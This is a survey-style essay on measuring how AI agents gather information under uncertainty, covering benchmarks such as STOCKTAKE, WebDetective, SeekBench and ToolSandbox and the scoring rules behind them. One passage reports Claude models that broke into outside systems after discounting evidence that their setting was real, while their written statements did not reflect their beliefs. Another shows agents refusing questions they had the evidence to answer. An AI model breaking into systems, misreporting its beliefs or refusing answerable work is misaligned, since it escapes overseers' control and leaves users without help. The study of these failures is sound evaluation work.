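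One way to look for this gap is to compare the agent with a reference policy, a scripted or computed strategy for the same task. But if the reference has access to the hidden facts, the comparison does not separate the two problems. Suppose again that a correct refund scores 10, a wrong one −20 and doing nothing 0. One agent is 70% sure that C2 is the duplicate and has no way to check. Its best option is to refund C2, which has an expected score of 1, and it does so. Another agent has read the records and knows that C2 is the duplicate, but does nothing. A reference that always has the answer scores 10, so the first agent falls short by 9 on average and the second by 10, and they look almost equally bad. If the reference had only the information that each agent had, the first agent would match it and the second would still fall short by 10.

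### A reference that gets the agent's own observations

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, built a reference of this second kind for a longer task. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden processes affect its costs, and it sees only their symptoms:

| Hidden process | Example of a problem | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Sales rise from 20 to 30 units a week for a season | Noisy sales figures and forecasts |
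| Supplier | The cheapest supplier ships nothing | A scorecard that makes the supplier look one grade better than it is |
| Freight | Shipping rates quadruple | A noisy price index |
| Port | Congestion holds every delivery for an extra week | Waiting times for ships |
| Quality | 6% of units are defective | A noisy inspection result |
| Canal | The Suez Canal closes | Ship counts, which drop in the same way in the first week of a closure and in a false alarm |

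Each week the agent reads a dashboard, places an order and writes a rationale for it. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes at least three weeks, while air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in storage or transit costs $1 a week. An agent that recognises a problem early can therefore deal with it cheaply.

A random seed fixes every hidden event and noisy reading before the episode starts, and the agent's actions cannot change them. All agents and reference policies therefore face the same 26 weeks for a given seed. Deb and Krishnan chose 50 seeds, favouring ones where several problems overlap, and scored each agent on a scale between two reference policies.

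The lower one, the *floor*, is a textbook ordering rule that ignores all the symptoms. Each week it orders enough to bring the total stock, on hand and in transit, up to a fixed target:

S = μL + zσ√L

Here μ is the average weekly demand (20), L is the number of weeks the stock has to cover (4), σ is the usual variation in demand (4), and z (1.67) is a safety factor that reflects how much more a shortage costs than storage. The target is 80 + 13.4, or about 93 units. If the importer has 66 units on hand or on the way, it should order 27 under this rule.

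The upper policy receives exactly the same observations as the agent. It keeps a belief state for each of the six processes and updates it every week by Bayes' rule. This is feasible because the processes don't influence one another, so the policy needs six small belief states instead of one enormous one. It then samples about 200 possible futures from its beliefs, estimates the cost of each action on a short list across those futures, and chooses the action with the lowest estimated cost.

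The agent's *skill score* is its position between the two:

skill = (floor's cost − agent's cost) ÷ (floor's cost − reference's cost)

On one seed, the floor spent $9,101, the reference averaged $6,932 over 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Claude therefore saved $562 relative to the floor, while the reference saved $2,169 by using the symptoms, which gives Claude a skill score of 0.26. The reference isn't a true optimum, because it considers only a few actions and can be unlucky, so scores can exceed 1, as they did in 33 of the 196 scored runs. Scores can also be negative.

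### Similar diagnoses and very different costs

Deb and Krishnan ran four models on all 50 seeds in July 2026. To find out what the agents had noticed, they had GPT-5 mini, which could not see the hidden events, read each week's rationale and list the processes the agent described as a current problem.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay | Mean skill | Median skill | Seeds cheaper than the floor |
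|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

The models named nearly the same share of problems, but two of them had negative average scores, meaning they did worse than a rule that ignores every symptom. DeepSeek beat that rule on more than half the seeds but scored far below it on some of the others.

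Some agents responded too little. On the seed in the example above, Claude diagnosed the port congestion in week 16 and immediately skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had no stock left, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit, most of them stuck behind the congestion it had diagnosed. Its shelves were empty for four weeks in a row, and each week cost at least $660.

Others overreacted. DeepSeek correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but it locked in its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight, and ordered 80 units when it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week. Its skill on that seed was −1.45.

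Deb and Krishnan also measured a *knowing-doing rate*, the share of weeks with a correctly named problem in which the agent ran out of stock. For every model, the rate was highest on the seeds with long port congestion, at 34% to 43%. It is a poor measure of bad decisions. All four models ran out more often in weeks they diagnosed correctly than in weeks they didn't (34% against 19% for Claude), probably because severe problems are easier to notice. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. On the long-congestion seeds, Claude had both the highest rate of the four models, 43%, and the highest skill, 0.70.

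Leaving a problem alone can also be the right decision. Deb and Krishnan fault GPT-5.4 for never paying for an inspection in 63% of the seeds with quality problems. But an inspection costs $40 and catches only about 70% of defects. In a batch of 20 units with 6% defective, it would catch 0.84 bad units on average. Each one caught saves at most $35 ($15 for rework and $20 for a lost sale), so the inspection saves at most about $29, which is less than it costs, and GPT-5.4 was right not to inspect a batch of this size.

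### What a fair reference leaves open

Deb and Krishnan disclose that the reference uses the true probabilities, such as the 85% chance that a congested port stays congested for another week (up to a limit of eight weeks), whereas the agents get only a description in words. Part of the gap between an agent and the reference may therefore come from the agent not knowing how long problems last. Ding and colleagues found with their box puzzles that missing probabilities can matter a great deal. This problem affects the comparison with the floor less, because the floor uses little more than the average demand, the delivery time and the costs, all of which are in the agents' instructions.

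A shortfall against the reference also doesn't show by itself that the agent knew what was wrong. Two agents can receive the same observations and draw different conclusions from them. To rule out poor inference, Deb and Krishnan have to rely on the rationales, and their test of these is lenient:

- It checks only whether the agent named the right process. An agent that writes "the port is congested" and expects the congestion to clear in a week gets full credit, even if it has badly misjudged the situation.
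- It counts a reported symptom as a diagnosis. An agent that copies a failed inspection result from the dashboard gets credit for noticing the quality problem.
- It has no penalty for false alarms. An agent that named all six processes every week would detect everything with no delay.

False alarms could explain some of the overspending by Grok and DeepSeek, the two models with negative scores. Deb and Krishnan don't report how many of these models' air orders coincided with a real disruption. For Claude, they report that about nine in ten did on the nine seeds where it did worse than the floor. The results still make it unlikely that Grok and DeepSeek did badly because they overlooked the disruptions altogether, but they may have misjudged how serious the disruptions were or how long they would last.

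### Coming across a solution and not opening it

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, so the information was clearly useful. They recorded whether the solution appeared in anything the agent read, and whether the agent then opened, ran or requested it. In Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, and in SWE-Bench Verified, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday tasks such as email through simulated apps, it was a command described as returning the complete solution.

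| Benchmark | Solution appeared | Agent interacted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover three models: GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on command-line tasks. Engländer and colleagues' conclusion that agents ignore most of the solutions they come across holds for SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench GLM-4.7 used about 63% of the solutions that appeared (49.9 ÷ 78.6). None of the three was among the strongest models when the study came out, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

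The agents could use the solutions when they attended to them. GPT-OSS-120B completed 56% of the Terminal-Bench tasks with the file present and 82% when the prompt told it to run the file. The researchers also tried a milder message, sent when the file first appeared, that asked the agent to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant to the task. This raised the share of runs in which the agent used the file from 37% to 53%.

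The agents seem to have overlooked the solution rather than avoided it as cheating or a possible trap. A language model reviewed the agents' reasoning in the runs where they ignored a solution. It found no case of suspicion, and a preference for solving the task independently in at most 5% of the runs. In more than 96% of these runs on SWE-Bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution. An agent could avoid the file without giving its reason, but two other results also suggest inattention. Renaming the file README.md, a name that agents routinely open, made almost no difference on Terminal-Bench. And when GPT-OSS-120B had more room to reason, it used 46% of the solutions it came across there, compared with 18% at the lowest setting.

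"Discovery" in this study therefore means only that the words were shown to the model. Many runs that look like failures to use information are probably failures to notice it. Agents that perform better don't necessarily notice more. With a dedicated file-editing tool, agents solved more of the SWE-Bench tasks but interacted with fewer of the solutions they came across.

### Having the evidence, using it and knowing when it is enough

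Question-answering tests can separate these steps more finely, because the designer knows which facts an answer needs. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced WebDetective, 200 questions that agents answer by searching a modified copy of Wikipedia. In one question, the agent must name the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes. The direct link is missing, so the agent has to find Cornes's brother, then the brother's stepmother, and then her husband. Each person's name is hidden until the agent visits the previous page in the chain.

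An agent has *sufficient knowledge* if it visited pages with all the necessary facts, or if it can supply the missing ones from memory when asked about them separately. It also qualifies if it took another route and a language model can answer the question from the pages it visited. Song and colleagues calculate two F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as Ask-F1 does. *Knowledge utilisation* rewards correct answers based on sufficient knowledge, and *good refusal* rewards declining to answer when knowledge is insufficient.

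GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 50.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge more often, 79% against 74%, but its good-refusal score was only 8.9% compared with Grok's 37.6%. The published scores imply these counts:

| Outcome, out of 200 questions | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient knowledge** | **158** | **148** |
| Correct answer | 88 | 84 |
| Wrong answer | 69 | 34 |
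| Refusal | 1 | 30 |
| **Insufficient knowledge** | **42** | **52** |
| Correct answer | 13 | 17 |
| Wrong answer | 27 | 16 |
| Refusal | 2 | 19 |

The accuracy figure does not show a large difference in behaviour. GPT-5 gave 96 wrong answers and Grok gave 50, because Grok refused 49 questions and GPT-5 refused only three. Grok had everything it needed to answer 30 of the 49 questions it refused, although Song and colleagues describe it as well calibrated.

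Even with sufficient knowledge, each model answered only about 56% of the questions correctly. To find out why, Song and colleagues gave each model the relevant evidence it had found, without the rest of its search history. In about a third of the cases where GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge, it answered correctly from this evidence alone but had failed in the original run, apparently because failed searches and irrelevant pages had distracted it. In another 18%, it couldn't answer even from the evidence alone. Some of these may be failures to remember rather than to reason, since "sufficient" knowledge can include a fact that the agent never looked up and recalls only when asked directly.

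In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) examine whether an agent knows when it has enough evidence. Their framework, SeekBench, rates the evidence at each step of a search from 0 to 2, with one point for being clear and one for being sufficient to answer the question. An ideal agent answers if and only if the rating reaches 2. People annotated 190 search records to develop the scheme, and GPT-4.1 mini then applied it to 28,493 more.

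All the agents were built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The ordinary model answered without ever reaching good evidence in 63.1% of runs. Examples in the prompt lowered this to 51.1%, and versions trained to search with reinforcement learning averaged 35.3%. The trained versions also more often failed to answer when they had good evidence, in 8.5% of runs compared with 3.0% for the ordinary model.

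Even when the trained agents answered with good evidence, they were right only 31.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% when they answered without supporting evidence. Shao and colleagues also measured what share of the agents' reasoning steps was supported by the information they had retrieved. The version with examples in its prompt had the highest share, at only 27%. The figure is low partly because it includes plans to search for something next, which usually go beyond the existing evidence. Fewer than 20% of plans were supported for every agent, compared with up to 63% of summaries of retrieved information.

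### Stated confidence in a game of hidden pieces

A tester can also ask the agent for its beliefs as probabilities and compare them with the truth. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, did this with a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's "Regent". The Regent is the king at first, but from the fourth turn on, players can secretly transfer the role to another piece. The model played against a simple program. On each turn, the model chose a move and gave the probability that the opponent's Regent was on each square it considered likely.

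Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures on squares where it had put the probability at 50% or more. Only one of the captured pieces was the Regent. Four other configurations did better, but on far fewer captures:

| Model | Correct captures at 50% confidence or more |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, larger token limit | 4 of 10 |
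| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 |

The models claimed knowledge that the game didn't give them, but these figures don't show that they overlooked clues. The opponent transferred the role at nearly random times, and even a purpose-built tracking program couldn't reliably do better than assuming that every piece was equally likely to be the Regent (about 8% each with 12 pieces left). The rules also limit the number of successes, since capturing the Regent ends the game, while a player can capture any number of wrong pieces before that. But a well-calibrated player would account for this by stating a lower probability.

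The stated beliefs often had little connection with the moves. Joshi looked at 91 captures Flash-Lite made on turns when it had named at least two possible squares for the Regent. In 74% of them, the captured piece was on a square it hadn't named. These captures may still be consistent with its beliefs, because a player can have ordinary tactical reasons to take a piece. In one game, Flash-Lite gave probabilities of 70% and 20% to two squares and none to a third, then captured a piece on the third for tactical reasons. The piece was the Regent, so the model won even though its belief was wrong.

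*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) found clearer contradictions between confidence and action. Models often bet against their own high-confidence predictions in a simulated prediction market, and they didn't reliably use a tool to look things up when their confidence was low. However, the researchers measured confidence in a separate set of questions, and a model's confidence may change during a task. Joshi avoided this problem by asking for the belief and the move in the same response.

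### Whether a rationale shows what the model believes

Most of these studies, and the failure patterns in HiL-Bench, depend on what the agents wrote. A specific rationale is useful evidence of what an agent noticed. When Claude wrote in *STOCKTAKE* that ships were waiting 15 days and that it had 104 units in transit, it had evidently read both numbers.

Omissions from a rationale are harder to interpret. Deb and Krishnan treat the rationales as a lower bound on what the agents knew, because an agent may keep track of a problem without mentioning it. But a rationale can make an agent look better informed than it is, for instance if the agent repeats a dashboard warning without working out what it means for the next delivery.

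A stated belief may also follow from the decision instead of guiding it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's reported confidence is more closely related to how committed it is to an answer than to whether the answer is right. If an agent tends to sound sure of whatever it has decided to do, high confidence before issuing a refund is weak evidence that it checked the records.

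Anthropic faced this problem in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The report covers tests in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and broke into outside systems. Anthropic at first accepted the models' written statements that they believed in the simulation. It later withdrew that conclusion, partly because separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise the same tool outputs as signs of a real system when shown each one on its own.

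Testers can show a model the same evidence without the task around it, much as Song and colleagues did with their clean versions. If the model interprets the evidence correctly in isolation but not during the task, it has the skill, and something about the task interferes. Testers can also study a model's behaviour without asking it for an explanation. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) borrows this approach from research on animals. It tests whether models can use their own confidence to choose what to do, and finds growing evidence of this ability in leading models released since early 2024.

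Behaviour alone can't always separate the two failures. When Lin and colleagues withheld a decisive record, an agent that acted anyway may have overlooked the gap, or noticed it and ignored it. A written rationale can help if it mentions the missing record. If it doesn't, the tester can point out the gap and run the episode again. If the agent then stops, it had probably overlooked the gap. If it acknowledges the gap and still acts, better searching won't fix the problem.

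## Turning a multi-step episode into a score

A tester who knows exactly what an agent looked up, asked and did still needs a rule to turn the episode into a score, and different rules can give the same episode full marks or zero.

### One refund under six rules

Suppose the refund for the duplicate charge depends on three facts. Two are in the records: C2 repeats an earlier payment, and it is still eligible for a refund. Only the customer knows the third, whether she wants the money on her card or as store credit. The agent opens C2's record but skips the eligibility check. It asks her where the money should go and how she first heard about the shop. Then it refunds C2 to her card, and C2 happens to be eligible.

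Six rules score this episode as follows:

- **Final state:** 1, because the right refund is in the database.
- **All-evidence rule:** 0, because the agent had not established one of the required facts before acting.
- **Evidence coverage:** 2/3, the share of required facts that the agent established.
- **Ask-F1** (the harmonic mean of question precision and blocker recall): 0.67. Half of its questions were relevant and they resolved the only gap, so the score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5.
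- **Milestones:** 0.75, with a quarter of the marks for each fact and a quarter for the correct refund.
- **Net payoff:** 3, using the earlier values (10 for a correct refund, −20 for a wrong one, −1 per lookup and −3 per question).

Three other agents are useful for comparison. A careful agent makes both lookups, asks only the useful question and refunds C2. A lucky guesser refunds C2 to the card immediately. A muddled agent gathers all three facts and then refunds C1.

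| Rule | Example agent | Careful agent | Lucky guesser | Muddled agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All-evidence rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence coverage | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ask-F1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Milestones | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Net payoff | 3 | 5 | 10 | −25 |

Checking only the final state gives the first three agents the same score. The all-evidence rule passes only the careful agent, but it gives zero both to an agent that missed one lookup and to an agent that reversed a genuine payment.

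The example agent's two scores of 0.67 have different causes. Reading the second record would raise only its coverage to 1, and dropping the irrelevant question would raise only its Ask-F1 to 1. Neither measure includes the refund, so the muddled agent scores 1 on both.

The lucky guesser has the highest net payoff because it had no deductions for gathering information. This measure is fair only when averaged over many episodes in which guesses can fail. A guesser that is right 70% of the time averages 1, while the careful agent still gets 5.

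No single row of the table is enough to score an episode. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, scores the result by comparing the final business records with the customer's goal, and scores the process with a separate set of rules on the order of steps, permissions and confirmations.

### At least one success, or success every time

A single attempt may succeed by luck, so testers often run each task several times. They can then report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or *pass^k*, the chance that all k succeed. Programmers used pass@k for code generation, where one working program among several is enough because automatic tests can identify it. τ-bench later introduced pass^k to measure consistency in customer service, where a customer can't choose the best of several attempts.

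If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in four attempts, there are six possible pairs of attempts. Five of the pairs contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%. Only one pair contains two successes, so pass^2 is 1/6, or 17%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

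The choice between pass@k and pass^k matters a great deal when agents guess. Suppose a missing detail has three equally likely values and the agent picks one at random on each attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is (1/3)³, or about 4%. An agent that finds out the value scores 100% on both. An agent that picks the same option on every attempt will be right every time on about a third of such tasks and never on the rest, so it scores about 33% on both. A low pass^k therefore exposes random guessing, but an agent that always makes the same guess can look perfectly reliable on the tasks where that guess is right.

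HiL-Bench and LHAW both report pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. HiL-Bench has some protection against lucky guesses because each task contains three to five blockers. Even if each blocker had only three possible values, a blind guesser facing four blockers would get them all right in 1.2% of single attempts and 3.7% of the time under pass@3. LHAW usually removes only one or two details. With one detail missing and nobody to ask, the five models that Pu and colleagues tested still solved about 45% to 60% of the MCP-Atlas variants under pass@3. With two missing, they solved about 36% to 44%. Some of these successes are sensible inferences, since the set deliberately includes details that an agent can work out. Others may not have needed the missing detail, because a run passes if it meets 75% of the checkpoints. In a task with four checkpoints,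 an agent could fail the one that depended on the missing detail and still pass.

Readers can't convert a published pass@3 into a pass^3. A pass@3 of 50% could mean that the agent always solves half the tasks, which gives a pass^3 of 50%, or that it has a 21% chance on every attempt at every task, which gives a pass^3 under 1%. GPT-4o's 2024 results on τ-bench's retail tasks were between these extremes, with a success rate of about 61% on single attempts and a pass^8 of about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

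Some newer work reports consistency separately. *T1-Bench* (2026) gives both pass@k and pass^k, and *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by the single-attempt success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. For the random guesser among three options, the last two measures both equal 0.11. But (2p − 1)² is also 1, a perfect score, for an agent that fails every time, so it is useful only alongside a success rate. In tests of 15 models released over about two years, Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved much less than accuracy.

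### Strict rules and partial credit

All-or-nothing scoring becomes harder to pass as the number of required steps grows. If an agent makes each of six required lookups 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes all six only 53% of the time. Strict scoring can also fail an agent for taking a different route. *T1-Bench* passes a conversation only if it reproduces every tool call, parameter and output in the reference solution, so an agent that learns the same fact from another tool can fail. SafeActBench is more flexible. In Lin and colleagues' final check of its scoring program, the program accepted all 89 trajectories in which an equivalent fact came from a different tool.

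Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, give partial credit. Their benchmark from Apple has 1,032 scenarios in which an agent uses phone-like tools to help a simulated user. In one of them, the user wants to send a text message while cellular service is off. The scenario has four *milestones*:

1. The agent turns on cellular service.
2. It looks up the contact, either before or after the first milestone.
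3. It calls the messaging tool with the right details, after both of the others.
4. The message database then contains the right phone number and roughly the right text.

A program compares each milestone with each turn of the conversation and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. It then looks for the pairing of milestones and turns that has the highest average similarity without breaking the required order. An agent that refunded C2 first and then established all three facts would get credit for the facts but not for the refund call, which came too early. It would score 0.75, the same as the example agent.

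Partial credit shows where a run broke down. In one episode, GPT-4o spent so long changing phone settings that it ran out of turns before finishing the task. The milestones it reached show that it solved the settings problem and found the user's location, whereas a final-state score would be zero. The drawback is that credit for completed steps can offset failure on the step that mattered most, as in the muddled agent's score of 0.75.

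ToolSandbox's remedy is the *minefield*, an event that must not happen and that reduces the whole episode's score to zero if it does. In one scenario, GPT-4 had to work out a length of time but had no tool for finding the current time. It made up the current time and called the tool that calculates time differences. Calling that tool was a minefield because any current time GPT-4 supplied would have been invented. A minefield can therefore penalize a guess even if the guess is right. In the refund example, the designer could make refunding C1 a minefield, which would reduce the muddled agent's score to zero.

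Minefields can also reward agents for doing nothing. In the scenarios where a necessary tool was missing, the small model Mistral-7B scored 76.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 42.0, although GPT-4o had a much higher overall average (73.0, compared with 29.8 for Mistral-7B). Lu and colleagues attribute such high scores to the weaker models' general failure to use tools, not to good judgment. Including these scenarios in the overall average therefore gives weaker models credit for that failure.

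Researchers sometimes turn the partial score back into a pass or a fail, using different thresholds. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, count a ToolSandbox episode as a success if it scores above 0.9. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) uses 0.55, so an episode scoring 0.75 would pass there but fail in the first study.

### Charging for information

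ToolSandbox's milestones don't penalise wasted effort, which Lu and colleagues track separately by counting turns. Ask-F1 penalises irrelevant questions, but less when a task has more blockers. An agent that resolves a task's only blocker and asks one irrelevant question scores 0.67 instead of 1. If the task has five blockers and the agent resolves them all, one irrelevant question lowers the score only to 0.91, although it takes just as much of the user's time.

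Another approach is to make gathering information use up a resource within the task. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a grid puzzle in which the agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 area around it, and this view may contain errors. SCAN widens the view for one step, MEASURE reveals hidden cells nearby, and INTERACT triggers whatever is in the next cell, which may be a key or a hazard. All three use energy, and the agent's moves are more likely to fail when its energy is low. A separate score adds up rewards and penalties along the way. The prompt includes a warning that actions have downsides, but no instruction to maximise the score or minimise the number of steps.

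These are the results of 50 games on the smallest grid and 50 on the largest:

| Model | 6 × 6: success | Score | Steps | 10 × 10: success | Score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 5.5 | 35.1 | 26% | −28.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 6.4 | 23.2 | 30% | −2.2 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | −0.2 | 43.1 | 38% | −22.3 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 3.7 | 30.8 | 32% | −8.8 | 52.7 |

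GPT-5 mini scanned and measured more early on than the other three models, and it had the best score and the fewest steps on both grids. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that this early work helped it avoid trouble later. But the averages for score and steps include only the games each model won. On the small grid, GPT-5 mini won 17 games and Gemini 3 Pro won 25. If Gemini's extra wins came from harder games, they would raise its average number of steps and make it look less efficient. Comparing only the games that both models won would avoid this.

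Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also stress that the ranking changes with grid size. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest success rate on these two grids, but on the 8 × 8 grid it won 28% of games, while Gemini 3 Flash won 42%. With 50 games per model, even that difference could be due to chance.

A third option is to leave the cost out of the score and report it next to the success rate. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, do this with Incognita, which changes how hard information is to reach. They took 18 retail tasks from τ-bench and kept the same criterion for the final state, but gave the agent access to the shop's systems in three different ways:

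| Access | Average success | Pairs of models told apart | Actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the tools itself | 83% | 0 of 6 | 13–14 |
| One assistant has all the tools | 74% | 0 of 6 | 13–14 |
| Six specialists each have some of the tools, and the agent isn't told which | 45% | 5 of 6 | 26 |

The third arrangement also raised the cost of an episode to $1.06, up from $0.25 to $0.47. GPT-5.2 took the most actions there, about 33 per episode, but succeeded 13% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 65% of the time. If Hsu and Lu had deducted the cost from the score, readers couldn't have told whether GPT-5.2 ranked last because it failed or because it was expensive.

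A program also classified the failures by comparing each trajectory with a reference solution. With six specialists, 118 of 216 runs failed, and in 94 of these the agent never tried to change anything. In 72 failures, the agent approached someone who held a fact it needed but never obtained the fact. Some of these failures may not be the agent's fault, because language models also played the specialists and could have answered a good question badly. The specialist setup also differed in other ways, such as the number of participants and their refusal to refer the agent to a colleague, so the fall in success can't be attributed to hidden information alone.

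### Errors in the scoring itself

A deterministic program always gives the same trajectory the same verdict, so its results are reproducible, but it also repeats any mistake in its rules. For example, all 656 of SafeActBench's reference solutions pass its program, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that every fact on their lists is necessary.

Language-model judges are needed when the wording of a reply matters, but they can be inconsistent or wrong. How much their errors could affect a score depends on how many results they decide. In Incognita, a model judged some of the replies, but only ten of the 210 failures depended on its judgment alone. In the other 200, the final database was wrong. Even if the judge was mistaken in all ten, correcting those errors would raise average success across the three arrangements by less than 2 points.

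A simulated user can spoil an episode before anyone scores it. Lu and colleagues reviewed 1,032 ToolSandbox conversations by hand. When GPT-4o played the user and was given only a goal, it invented facts in 12.4% of conversations and disobeyed its instructions in 6.2%. In one case, the user wanted to postpone a reminder, and when the agent asked what the reminder was about, the user made up a doctor's appointment. Telling the simulated user what it did and didn't know, and giving it sample conversations, lowered these rates to 7.0% and 0.8%. The remaining errors were about equally common with three different agents, so they probably affected the agents' scores more than their ranking.

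### The same model in another harness

Lin and colleagues ran each SafeActBench configuration three times on the 570 interactive cases. The standard deviation of the success rate across runs was only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. If every case had independently had a 60% chance of success in each run, it would have been about 2 points. The agents must therefore have succeeded and failed on mostly the same cases each time. One reason may be that these episodes have no simulated customer to add variation.

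Changing the harness had a larger effect on individual cases. Lin and colleagues counted a case as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded. By this measure, Qwen3.8-Flash solved 134 of the 570 cases (23.5%) in only one of its two harnesses, 75 in Qwen Code and 59 in Inspect. Since repeated runs varied so little, chance probably explains few of these differences. But they largely cancelled out, so average success was only 2.8 points higher in Qwen Code, which is within the margin of error.

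Similar average scores can also hide different kinds of mistakes. In ZCode, GLM-5.2 failed 66% of the single-action cases by acting too early and 1% by not acting. In Inspect, it failed 29% by acting too early and 37% by not acting. The total failure rate was almost the same, but a company worried about mistaken refunds would much prefer the agent's behavior in Inspect.

No harness was better for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 4.4 points higher in its own family's harness than in Inspect, while GLM-5.2 scored 6.8 points lower. The choice of harness can also change how models rank. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Qwen3.8-Flash when each used its own family's harness (62.6% against 62.1%) and slightly lower when both used Inspect (58.4% against 59.3%). These gaps are too small to show which model is better, and a leaderboard that listed only one harness would make the ranking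 look more certain than it is.

### Why scores from different benchmarks don't share a scale

Success means something different on each of these tests:

| Benchmark | What counts as success | How attempts are combined |
|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | A correct result that depends on every blocker | At least one of three |
| LHAW (MCP-Atlas variants) | At least 75% of checkpoints | At least one of three |
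| τ-bench | The right final database and the required information in the replies | Average of single attempts |
| SafeActBench | Every required fact, then the exact actions | Average of three runs |
| AgentAbstain | The right choice in both versions of a task | One run of each version |

Differences in the last column alone can change a ranking. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every attempt would score 94% under pass@3, 60% under an average of single attempts, and 22% under pass^3.

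The benchmarks also have different baseline scores. An agent that ignores the content of its tasks can score at most 25% on AgentAbstain, while one that returns only empty responses reportedly scores 38% on τ-bench. On *STOCKTAKE*, an agent scores zero if it only does as well as a simple ordering rule. Difficulty differs too, since Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never passed without help.

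Averaging several benchmarks would not remove these differences, and it could hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would lose very little in an average. Comparisons are most trustworthy when the models ran on the same tasks with the same harness, simulated user and scoring rule. If researchers also publish the outcome of every attempt, readers can calculate pass@k or pass^k themselves.

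## What changes the behaviour: instructions, memory and training

Developers can make an agent guess less by rewording its instructions, keeping notes for it, adding a step to its routine, or training the model. Any of these might improve the agent's judgment about when a check is worthwhile, or might only make it check more often, regardless of need. Either effect can raise the score on a test where information has been deliberately left out of many tasks. More checking doesn't always help, even on such a test. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question per task, it completed no more tasks than it did without that requirement. To tell these effects apart, a tester has to compare how much the agent searched or asked with how well it did, preferably on tasks with and without missing information.

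### One sentence in the prompt

Park and colleagues tested instructions on their grid, where an agent has to find tasks and complete them in the right order. They wrote four prompts that were identical except for one sentence. The basic prompt had no advice on strategy, and the other three added an instruction to explore by favouring unvisited cells, to exploit by favouring tasks that were ready to complete, or to balance the two so as to finish in the fewest steps. GPT-4.1 made the fewest exploration errors and had its highest success rate when told to explore. It made the fewest exploitation errors when told to exploit, but succeeded less often.

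The advice to explore worked because GPT-4.1 had been exploring too little on maps where the main difficulty was finding the tasks. That doesn't mean the model got better at judging when to explore. If it had already found everything it needed on a map, the same advice could make it waste moves.

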